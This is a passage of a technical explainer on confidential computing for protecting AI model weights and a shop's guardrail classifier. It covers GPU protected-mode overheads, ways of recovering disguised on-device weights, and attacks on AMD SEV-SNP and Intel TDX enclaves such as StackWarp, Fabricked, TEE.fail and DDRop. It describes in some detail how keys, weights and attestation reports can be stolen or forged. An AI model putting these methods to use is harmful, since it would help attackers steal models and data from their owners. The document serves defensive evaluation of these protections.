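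The GPU uses a private signing key, fused into it during manufacture, for attestation. But the weights are only as safe as the CPU's enclave, because the VM holds them in readable form before encrypting them for the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the VM can copy them even if the GPU works perfectly. NVIDIA requires Intel TDX or AMD SEV on the CPU, and recommends the SEV-SNP version of the latter.

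Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator obtains the decryption key. The processor would then need no enclave, because it would only pass along data it couldn't read. For accelerators with no protected mode, they suggest attaching the device directly to the confidential VM, which is weaker because the weights cross the connection unencrypted.

Outsiders have had difficulty checking NVIDIA's design because it is proprietary and highly complex. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how it works. They tested whether data stayed protected on different paths between processor and GPU, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

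#### Connections between GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast links called NVLink. For servers with eight H100s, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which protects the PCIe connection between processor and GPU. Blackwell servers can also encrypt NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, the next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

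A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential VM exchange data with a GPU directly, without bounce buffers. Both the processor and the GPU have to support it. Asad and Grunseid write that the hardware and driver support their system needed was not yet available in June 2026.

### How much speed the GPU protection costs

Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the processor and the GPU, because calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the processor may send the GPU about 180 commands. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode raised the time for each command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds, which made each step in a synthetic test 2.4 times as long. When they used CUDA graphs to bundle the commands into one, the step took 4% longer than without protection.

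Copying each new token back to the processor can slow inference even more. Inference software normally starts the next step during this copy, but protected mode makes it wait. Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the two overlap again, though common inference programs didn't yet do this by default.

With several GPUs, encryption also reduced NVLink bandwidth by 11–18%. The table shows the combined effect on different models.

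| Study | Hardware | Parameters | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 billion | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 30 billion | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | 8 billion | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | 72 billion, compressed | 1–32 at once | under 1% |
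| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, no overlap in either mode | 120 billion | 16 / 32 / 64 at once | 2.8% / 2.4% / 1.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | 229 billion | 32 at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 229 billion | 32 at once | about 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300, short inputs | 397 billion | 4–256 at once | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300, long inputs | 397 billion | 4–256 at once | 1.0–3.6% |

The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, confidential speed, while the table gives the loss relative to normal speed. The wait for the first token also rose, by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. An earlier H100 study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), found smaller throughput losses of 4–8%,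 which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

NVIDIA's figures come from its July 2026 post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. NVIDIA promises 98% of normal performance in the subtitle, but only two of the post's 14 throughput measurements reached that level.

Software seems to matter more than model size. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the 8-billion-parameter model lost far more speed than the one with 229 billion. On Blackwell, Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to protected mode, about 30% without it, and over 100% with few simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid also work for a confidential computing company, so the lowest figures come mostly from firms with a commercial interest in them. A buyer should test the exact software it plans to use.

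Larger batches spread the fixed overhead of each command over more requests, which fits the falling losses of the 120-billion-parameter model. But they don't always help when a model runs on several GPUs. On eight B200s, the loss rose from about zero with one to eight simultaneous requests to 5.4% with 64, as encrypted traffic between GPUs took up more of the time.

Short answers also suffer a greater performance loss on several GPUs. With eight B200s, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048, because reading the prompt requires a burst of encrypted traffic, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A guardrail classifier usually returns only a few tokens, so its loss would be high on a multi-GPU server. The shop's classifier fits on one GPU, so it avoids this overhead.

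For a single H100, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point. Their larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in protected mode, rather than the usual 40, so a test at light load could underestimate how many GPUs a busy service needs. Training is also slower. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–13% longer on eight GPUs in their better configurations, while Tinfoil reports an 18–32% effect on training throughput.

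### An example with 70 billion parameters

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two. That leaves at most 20 GB of their combined 160 GB for everything else, mainly the key-value cache. In a model built like Llama 3 70B, each token takes about 0.33 MB of cache, so 20 GB would hold roughly 60,000 tokens across all users. The operator of a busy service might prefer four H100s.

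Renting a confidential machine with more than one H100 may be difficult. Google Cloud's have only one GPU each, according to Wang and colleagues. To fit the model on one H100, the owner would have to compress the weights to one byte per parameter, or 70 GB, and accept a small cache. A single B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, enough to hold the uncompressed model with 43 GB left for the cache. Using one GPU also means there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

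Asad and Grunseid give two different speeds for encrypted transfers to a B200 without explaining the difference, so the loading time is a range.

| Transfer to one B200 | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds |
| Encrypted, higher figure | about 10 GB/s | 14 seconds |
| Encrypted, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

Encryption adds about 11 to 37 seconds each time the server loads the model. Downloading it over a 10-gigabit connection would take at least 112 seconds, so the extra time may hardly matter at startup. The shop's 16-gigabyte classifier would take 1.6 to 4.6 seconds to transfer.

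The bottleneck is each GPU's encrypted connection, which uses only about one processor core, however many are available. Several GPUs can load their shares of the weights in parallel. The loading delay becomes a serious problem if the weights don't stay on the GPU. If a service switches between two large models, the delay recurs at every switch. If it keeps part of a model in ordinary memory, some of the delay may recur for every token.

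### Where enclaves fit in weight security

Encrypted inference protects only the copies of the weights that go through it. A thief who finds an unencrypted backup or a checkpoint left over from training doesn't need to attack the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying unencrypted copies after preparing the model for deployment. For the most dangerous models, they also suggest training inside an enclave, so that even the owner's staff never have direct access to the weights.

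Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, defined five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to stop attackers ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, where available, with three requirements:

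- The enclave resists physical attacks.
- The encryption key originates in the enclave and stays there.
- Auditors have examined the code, and someone has signed the approved version.

The second requirement rules out the shop's office program as a key service for such a model. The first is harder to meet because vendors don't promise protection against physical attacks. An owner who needs SL4 today would also have to guard the building, so an enclave in someone else's data centre wouldn't be enough.

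RAND's later report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), puts more emphasis on securing the whole building. It proposes purpose-built sites that divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. It also calls for formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, and says operators can build them with proven technology. They would be excessive for a shop's fraud classifier, whose theft would cost the shop money but wouldn't endanger the public.

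### Phones and other small devices

A company that ships a model in a phone app gives it to people who control the phone. Arm TrustZone sets aside a fixed, limited amount of memory, and phone makers restrict which outside developers can use it. Abdollahi and colleagues note that newer Android phones can run isolated virtual machines, but these rely on Android's hypervisor for protection, not on hardware. Arm CCA doesn't have TrustZone's memory limit, but phones would need processors that support it.

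An enclave can run a model larger than its memory by loading a few weights at a time. *TensorShield* (2025) describes an earlier system, Occlumency, that does this and warns that such methods can be very slow. A phone's GPU also usually sits outside the enclave. Many designs therefore shield only part of the model and run the rest on the GPU, where the phone's owner can copy the unshielded part.

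#### Splitting the model

DarkneTZ, an early design, puts some layers in the enclave and leaves the others readable. This is vulnerable because developers usually build a private model by training a public one further on their own data. An attacker can copy the exposed layers, replace the hidden ones with layers from the public model, and retrain the result on a small amount of data.

The 2024 TEESlice study made this problem widely known. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, lists attacks that use the public model among those TEESlice was designed to resist. TEESlice splits the model before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the enclave, while small private slices inside the enclave learn everything that comes from the developer's data. The exposed part therefore contains nothing secret, but the developer has to train the model this way from the start.

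TensorShield protects only the blocks of weights whose exposure would help an attacker most. This saves time, but its security depends on identifying the right blocks.

#### Disguising the exposed weights

Other designs keep the weights outside the enclave but disguise them, which is called obfuscation. A simple version shuffles the columns of each weight matrix and multiplies each column by a secret number. If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W to get Y = XW, the developer ships W′ = WPD instead of W, where P shuffles the columns and D scales them. The GPU calculates XW′, which equals YPD. The enclave stores P and D, so it can undo both and recover Y with much less work than the original multiplication.

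An attacker can again use the public model to recover the secret. Rescaling a column changes its length but not its direction, and further training usually changes the direction only slightly. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and training changes the first to (3.1, 4.0). The developer doubles it and ships (6.2, 8.0). The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The shipped column's similarity is 0.9999 with (3, 4) and 0.02 with (4, −3), so the attacker can easily tell that it came from (3, 4).

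The attacker then finds that the shipped column is 2.02 times as long as the public one. Dividing the shipped column by 2.02 gives (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the secret values. Real columns have thousands of entries, which makes accidental matches even less likely.

*MirageNet* (2026) describes recovering weights by this kind of comparison and adds that disguising only some of the weights can make those weights easier to find. Sorted weights normally form a smooth curve, and the disguised weights stand out as irregularities. The attacker can then improve the copy by querying the original model.

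*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) shows that common disguises for model weights share one mathematical form, and it presents a systematic attack on that form. An earlier attack, ArrowMatch, matches shuffled and rescaled columns with those of a public model. Another, LoRO, also works on designs that add a sparse mask, which alters selected weights, but it relies heavily on hand-made rules. The paper also proposes two new disguises to block its systematic attack. They date from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test them.

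*Amulet* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that its disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. It needs the enclave only before and after each run of the model, not at every layer, but answers still take up to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. Such a proof also holds only if an attacker can observe no more than it assumes, and a phone's owner can observe a great deal, including how the enclave accesses memory.

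#### What this means for a classifier on a phone

If the shop put its fraud classifier in its phone app, it should assume that a determined customer could recover most of the weights stored outside the enclave. The risk is greatest if the shop built the classifier from a public model, because the customer can then compare the classifier's weights with the public ones. Training from scratch would prevent this comparison but might produce a worse classifier.

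Even if the weights stayed perfectly secret, the customer could run the app offline and try thousands of invented complaints without the shop noticing, which is what the shop hid the weights to prevent. The customer could also change the app to report a low fraud score. The shop should therefore keep the classifier that authorizes refunds on its server, where it can limit how often each customer tries. A smaller classifier on the phone could still warn honest customers about missing details, provided the shop trains it separately and never relies on its output to make a payment.

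## Attacks on enclaves by software on the host

If the shop keeps its fraud classifier in an enclave on a rented server, the cloud provider's hypervisor can't read the enclave's memory directly. But the hypervisor still controls when the enclave runs, which physical memory it uses and when it receives interrupts, and the provider's firmware sets up the machine before the enclave starts. Attackers have used each of these kinds of control against enclaves.

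Attacks on an enclave by host software cause either leaks or breaks. A leak reveals secrets but leaves the enclave's code and data intact, while a break lets the host change them or forge an attestation. Programmers can often reduce a leak by writing the enclave's software differently, but a break usually needs a fix from the chip maker.

### Leaks through timing and memory pages

Suppose the guardrail compares each complaint with a secret list of suspicious phrases and stops at the first match. A complaint that matches the third phrase takes less time than one that matches the three-hundredth, so the host learns roughly where in the list the match was. The host can measure these differences finely. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) mentions SEV-Step, a tool that uses a timer to interrupt a confidential VM repeatedly, potentially after every instruction.

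The host can also track which parts of memory an enclave uses. The hypervisor assigns the virtual machine's physical pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, so it can withdraw one. The next time the program accesses that page, the virtual machine stops and the hypervisor receives the page number. This doesn't expose the page's contents, but the page number alone may be enough to infer something about the data the program is processing.

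For example, a language model begins by looking up each token of its input in a table with one row per token. In a model built like Llama 3 8B, a row holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, so it fills 8 kilobytes, or two pages. If the model runs on the main processor, a host that can tell which pages the lookup touched could work out almost exactly what the customer wrote. On a GPU in protected mode, the lookup normally happens in the GPU's own memory, where the host can't use this method.

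### Ciphertext side channels

SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the ciphertext depends on both the block's contents and its address. The same contents at the same address always produce the same ciphertext, so a host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a block has returned to an earlier value.

For example, the guardrail might write 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal in a block whose other bytes never change. The block then has only two possible ciphertexts, and the host can identify the one for approval when a payment follows. This reveals nothing new, because the host carries the payment message anyway, but the host could use the same method on a secret key that a program processes one bit at a time.

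Programmers normally protect keys with constant-time code, which takes the same steps and accesses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. This prevents timing and page-access leaks but not leaks through ciphertext, because the code still writes different values to the same address. In 2021, the CipherLeaks attack used ciphertext to break constant-time cryptography on AMD's processors. It looked for repeated values in the area where the processor saves a virtual machine's registers, according to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026).

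Encrypting the same data differently at each address does not give complete protection either. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) points out that the hypervisor can move encrypted pages to new physical addresses. The processor re-encrypts each page for its new address, so the host can compare blocks that were originally at different addresses.

Two attacks use the channel against neural networks. HyperTheft leaks a model's weights, and CipherSteal leaks users' inputs. Against the shop, they could expose the classifier and customers' complaints. Both depend on ciphertext that the host can read, so they don't directly apply to a model in a GPU's protected memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the main processor, the host would also have to record and interpret an enormous amount of ciphertext, so it is unclear how much of the shop's classifier an attacker could recover.

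### Leaks from inside the processor

Processors count events such as cache misses and report how much power they use. Shen and Qin cite attacks that extracted cryptographic secrets from both the event counts and the power readings. A recent attack, PowerHooK, makes the processor speculatively repeat parts of the victim's code until the faint power signal becomes clear enough to reveal bytes of an encryption key. AMD considers PowerHooK a new way to exploit known weaknesses and notes that it relies on access to RAPL, the processor's power-reporting interface.

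*SKYFALL*, made public in November 2026, describes an attack that reads data more directly. Data in the processor's cache is unencrypted, and the processor uses a short hash of an item's address to guess where in the cache the item is. According to the paper, privileged software can choose an address whose hash matches that of the protected data's address. The processor then briefly works with the protected data before it detects the mistake, much as in Spectre attacks, and the attacker can recover some of it. Careful programming helps little, because every program has to bring its data into the processor to use it.

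### What the length of an answer reveals

Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is. In the rule module's output, `[{"result": true}]` has 18 characters and `[{"result": false}]` has 19, so someone who saw only the encrypted reply could tell an approval from a refusal.

A language model's server leaks more information if it sends each token as soon as the model produces it. The length of each encrypted message then reveals the length of a token. The word "approved" is two letters longer than "denied", and a long series of token lengths rules out most sentences. The host and anyone else on the network path can see this traffic without attacking the enclave.

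The server can hide the length of each token by sending the whole answer at once. But if the model runs on a GPU, the host can still count the encrypted transfers that carry each new token back to the CPU and measure the time between them.

### StackWarp

A running program keeps its return addresses and many of its temporary values in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer holds the address of the top of the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer.

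Most server processors also use hyperthreading, in which one physical core runs two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found an undocumented control bit that turns the stack engine on or off for a whole core. If the hypervisor flips the bit on one thread while a confidential VM runs on the other, it can shift the VM's stack pointer by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes at a time. The program in the VM then returns to the wrong point in its code or uses the wrong value.

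In tests, the researchers logged in over the network without the right password, gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and ran their own code in its kernel. They also recovered a private RSA key from one faulty signature. To save time, RSA software often computes a signature in two halves, one for each of the key's secret prime numbers. If only one half is wrong, the faulty signature differs from the correct one by a multiple of one prime but not the other, which is enough to factor the key. If the shop's guardrail signed refunds with RSA, the provider could recover the signing key this way and issue refunds of any size.

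A Wasm sandbox around the refund rules wouldn't prevent this. The sandbox keeps return addresses where the module can't change them, but they are still on an ordinary stack, and the hypervisor moves the stack pointer from outside.

An earlier attack from the same institute, CacheWarp, could make a confidential VM continue with an old value from memory. In principle, a host could have used it to restore the shop's refund count without touching the disk. AMD corrected that flaw with a microcode update on Zen 3 processors and fixed it in Zen 4. (Microcode is the processor's own updatable internal program.)

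### Fabricked

A modern AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the cores, the memory and other devices. When the machine starts, the motherboard's firmware sets up part of the routing. The cloud provider controls this firmware, so AMD doesn't trust it and relies on the security processor to catch dangerous settings.

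Schlüter and colleagues found that the security processor did not check whether the firmware had locked the routing settings, and that the network applied its rules for devices to the security processor's memory traffic before its rules for memory. Malicious firmware and a malicious hypervisor could therefore divert the messages the security processor sends to set up the table of page owners. The machine would report a successful start, but the table would still contain whatever the host had put there.

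Control of this table undoes most of SEV-SNP's protection, as the researchers showed in two ways:

- The host turned on debug mode after a virtual machine had passed attestation, so it could decrypt and change the machine's memory. This took 1.6 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine could not detect it.
- The host started an altered virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a genuine one. The resulting report matched the expected value every time.

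The shop's office program checks both the debug setting and the measurement, and both checks would have passed.

An intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor may be unable to carry out this attack, because some motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This restriction is much less of an obstacle to large cloud providers, since many have their own motherboards. The researchers tested one Zen 5 server and could not try the attack on a commercial cloud.

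AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10 and counts no loss of confidentiality, even though the researchers used the flaw to read memory. StackWarp's score of 4.6 also leaves out confidentiality, despite the stolen RSA key. Both scores are also lower because the attacker needs administrator rights. This makes them a poor guide for confidential computing customers, who pay for protection against attackers with those rights.

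Fabricked is one of a series of attacks on the security processor's use of memory, many from the same group at ETH Zurich. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor write values they chose. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes how to make the security processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory, which gives the host read and write access to a fully attested virtual machine. In XCA's *Mior* (2026), malicious firmware sends the security processor's traffic to a device the attacker controls. The device lets the start-up checks pass while important protections stay uninitialised, and the host can then change memory and forge reports much as in Fabricked.

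### Forged reports from EPYC Milan processors

A verifier can normally rely on the firmware version in a chip's certificate, because AMD ties the signing key to it with a chain of hashes. Each chip has a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, and calculates the seed for every lower version number by hashing the one above it:

s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), and so on.

Firmware with version number 5 receives a key based on s₅. It can calculate s₄ but not s₆, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore can't sign as newer firmware. But anyone who learns s₂₅₅ can calculate the key for every version.

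Shen and Qin extracted this root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, without opening the server. Their attack combines two flaws:

- The start-up code built into the chip can load old firmware with a weakness that AMD disclosed in 2021. The researchers used it to run their own code on the security processor. AMD can't change the built-in code, and it accepts old firmware indefinitely.
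- The chip stores the seed in fuses, which it protects from reading but not from writing. Code on the security processor can use this gap to recover the seed.

The weakness from 2021 gives an attacker only the keys for old versions, which a careful verifier rejects. With the root seed as well, the attacker can forge a report for any version, even one that AMD hasn't released. The attacker could write the report on an ordinary computer, without an enclave.

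The alternative signing key that some cloud providers use is no safer than the chip's normal key, because the normal key protects the channel through which providers receive the alternative.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. This is unconvincing because that flaw remains exploitable on every Milan processor. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which prevents the first step. Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse weakness only on Milan, so later chips may or may not have it.

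### Which fixes a verifier can see

| Attack | What the attacker controls | EPYC series affected | Fix | Can a verifier check for the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | The hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Microcode, July 2025 | Yes, but AMD lists no value for the 8004 |
| Fabricked | The hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware | 7003, 8004, 9004, 9005 | Firmware, November and December 2025 | Yes |
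| Milan seed extraction | The host, including the memory chip that holds its firmware | 7003 (Milan) | None | No, because the attacker can claim any version |

Zhang and colleagues found StackWarp's underlying fault in every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the 7001 and 7002 series as unaffected. These older chips don't support SEV-SNP, which probably explains the difference.

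AMD's two bulletins give the lowest version numbers that a verifier should accept. The values are hexadecimal:

| EPYC series | Microcode, for StackWarp | SEV-SNP firmware, for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | DE (47 on Milan-X) | 1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 | None listed | 1C |
| 9004 | 56 (51 on Genoa-X, 1B on Bergamo) | 1C |
| 9005 | 51 (4E on Turin Dense) | 5 |

The office program has to identify the processor before it compares versions, because firmware version 5 includes the Fabricked fix on a 9005 but is far too old on a 9004. The values for the 7003 stop only an attacker who hasn't extracted a seed, so the shop should refuse that series altogether.

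These minimums also go out of date. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD dates its SEV firmware fix for Mior and its microcode fix for SKYFALL to 12 August 2026. AMD planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and in December for Mior. An office program that still used the 2025 values would accept machines that had neither fix.

### Intel TDX

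Published software attacks on Intel TDX are much rarer. One of them, Heckler, also works against SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*. A malicious hypervisor sends unexpected interrupts to the virtual machine. The guest kernel handles each one as usual, which can change a program's data or control flow. Zhang and colleagues report that vendors and developers have since mitigated attacks of this kind.

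The short list doesn't prove that TDX is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to test it for a flaw like Fabricked but couldn't run any experiments, because Intel doesn't publish how its processors route memory traffic or check the firmware's settings. Google's security reviewers considered malicious firmware and found no weakness in TDX, but they complained about missing specifications and source code. AMD has published much of its security processor's firmware, which made the attacks easier to find and helped the researchers explain to AMD what to fix.

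### Defences for a rule module and for a large model

| Defence | What it addresses | Small rule module | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Timing and page access | Practical | Only for parts of the model |
| Random masks | Ciphertext | Practical | Probably too slow on the main processor |
| Ciphertext hiding | Ciphertext | Works without changes | Works without changes |
| Turning off hyperthreading | StackWarp and some timing leaks | Little cost | Some loss of speed |
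| Padding | Length and total time | Practical | Expensive |
| Minimum firmware versions | Known breaks | Necessary | Necessary |

A rule module has so few steps that a programmer can make them all constant-time. The guardrail with the secret phrase list would compare every complaint with every phrase, even after a match, and check a fixed number of characters each time. The 200-dollar rule doesn't need to be constant-time because its contents aren't secret.

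Most of a large model's arithmetic already follows the same steps for any input of a given length, but the exceptions are harder to remove. The program could hide the token lookup by reading the whole table each time. For the Llama-sized model, this adds about 1 gigabyte of reads per token to the roughly 15 gigabytes of other weights, which is an acceptable overhead. However, some models also choose which groups of weights to use for each token, and hiding that choice would mean running every group, which removes the reason for having groups. The developer would also have to find every such choice in inference software that other people wrote and often update.

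A program can protect data from ciphertext comparison by combining each value with a new random number before writing it to memory, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertext. This adds little computation for the few hundred bytes a rule module handles, but much more for a model on the main processor, which writes a huge number of intermediate results for every token.

Ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, is the better choice for both where it is available. Asad and colleagues note that a virtual machine can require it, so the shop can refuse to start the guardrail without it. Ciphertext hiding does not prevent leaks through timing or page access.

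In The Hacker News, Zhang advises operators to consider temporarily turning off hyperthreading for confidential VMs with especially high integrity requirements, in addition to installing AMD's updates. The provider has to turn off hyperthreading because the setting applies to the physical machine, but SEV-SNP's attestation report includes the setting, so the office program can check it. The change won't noticeably slow a rule module that handles ten refunds an hour. It might slow a model that runs on the main processor, but a model on a GPU does most of its computation there.

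Padding also suits the rule module, which can return a reply of fixed length after a fixed delay, such as 20 milliseconds. It can work for the classifier too if the guardrail extends every complaint to the same number of tokens and sends longer ones to staff. Padding a chatbot's answers takes much more computation. Dummy data hides the length of an answer from anyone watching the network, but the host could still count the transfers from the GPU, so the model would have to keep generating tokens after the answer was complete. If the average answer had 200 tokens and the longest 2,000, the model would generate ten times as many tokens. Rounding lengths up to the next multiple of 250 tokens would take far less computation but still reveal roughly how long each answer was.

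None of these measures can replace firmware updates, because a host that can rewrite the enclave's memory can also remove whatever protection the programmer added. But AMD took about three to four months to release its first fixes after researchers reported StackWarp and Fabricked. During those months, even a machine with the newest firmware was vulnerable, and no verifier could have detected this.

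## Attacks on enclaves by people with access to the hardware

A hypervisor can attack an enclave only through software, but a technician in the data centre can open the server and attack the hardware. Everything the processor stores in memory travels over the memory bus, the wiring that connects it to the memory modules. A technician can plug an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot to observe or alter that traffic. In the year beginning in autumn 2025, researchers published four such attacks on Intel's and AMD's server enclaves. The parts for the cheapest attack cost under $50, and those for the most expensive cost under $1,000.

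### What server enclaves gave up

Early SGX chips protected a small amount of memory thoroughly. *TEE Anchor* notes that their encryption changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time. For each block of memory, the processor also kept a counter that rose with every write and a checksum that tied the data to the counter. Further levels of counters protected these counters, and the top level never left the processor. If someone put back an old block, the check failed because the counter no longer matched. This guaranteed that the data was current, a property called freshness.

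The drawback was that reading one block could also require reading a counter on every level. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, explains that each extra level covers eight times as much memory but uses more bandwidth and storage. Going from the first chips' 128 megabytes to a terabyte would take five more levels.

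Intel therefore removed the counters from its server chips and switched to a deterministic form of encryption, AES-XTS. As on AMD's chips, the same data at the same address now always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's engineers compared the two designs and reported that the new one loses no protection against software attacks but provides neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks. It keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who watches it as the data changes. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP lack freshness for the same reason.

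### TEE.fail: reading keys from the bus

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues snooped on an enclave's memory bus to see which addresses a program used, since the bus carries addresses unencrypted. The equipment for such work reportedly cost about $170,000, so it seemed out of reach for most attackers.

In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues intercepted traffic to the DDR5 memory that current servers use, for under 1,000 dollars. They built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with an outdated, second-hand logic analyser. The interposer is passive, so it can read traffic but not change it.

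The equipment could observe only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers worked out which addresses belonged to that channel and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted there. They also emptied the processor's caches to force the data onto the bus, and controlled the enclave's execution so they could record at the right moment. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's software as well as a few minutes of physical access to the machine.

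Their main target was a small Intel enclave that holds each machine's provisioning key. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, for both SGX and TDX. It makes signatures with ECDSA, a common method in which a signature contains two public numbers, r and s:

s = (h + r·d) / k

Here h is a hash of the message, d is the private key, and k is a secret random number that the program uses once. (All the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number.) Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

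d = (s·k − h) / r

The signing program processes k a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it picks a value from a precomputed table (four-bit groups would give 16 possible values) and writes it to memory. Because the encryption is deterministic, equal values produce equal ciphertexts. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table's entries and recovered k from a single signature by matching the ciphertexts they saw on the bus against it.

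The researchers attacked machines that had all of Intel's updates and passed attestation as fully trusted. Using the provisioning key, they could sign a report with any contents, even for software running on an ordinary computer with no enclave.

#### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

The researchers also used the forged reports to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, without breaking the GPU itself. They could present a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own.

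Combining that report with a forged TDX report made an unprotected workload appear to run in a confidential VM with a protected GPU. They used this against two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX, including a front end for a language model.

This is a serious problem for anyone who releases model weights after checking both reports. A forged processor report can contain the attacker's public key, so the key service would encrypt the data key with it, and the attacker could decrypt the weights on any computer.

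#### The effect on AMD

The researchers recovered a private signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. OpenSSL's code was constant-time and the machine had ciphertext hiding turned on, but neither protection stops an interposer from reading ciphertext on the bus. If the shop's guardrail signed refunds with ECDSA, a technician could probably steal its key in the same way.

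The published results don't include AMD's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* points out that Intel keeps attestation keys in main memory, where they cross the bus.

The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two earlier attacks worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. One of them, WireTap, came from largely the same team as TEE.fail. It used a passive interposer to extract an SGX attestation key, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

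Battering RAM is an active attack. According to Keysight (2025), its board grounds two address wires, so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cell. An attacker can then copy an enclave's ciphertext through the second address and put it back later. Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes to BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the same group. KU Leuven, the university behind both attacks, says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

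| Attack | Memory | What the board does | Cost of parts | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Listens | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Under $50 | Reading and changing SGX memory; false attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Listens | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; a program's signing key on SEV-SNP |
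| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | Forged attestation and debug mode on TDX; narrower effects on SEV-SNP |

### DDRop: making the processor read old data

Battering RAM's manipulation of the address wires is impractical on DDR5 because DDR5 sends commands to memory in a new format. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues found another way to alter what an enclave reads. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call their attack the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

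A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. When the processor sends a write, the DDRop board corrupts the command and blocks the module's error alert. The module discards the write, but the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The next time the processor reads that address, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly.

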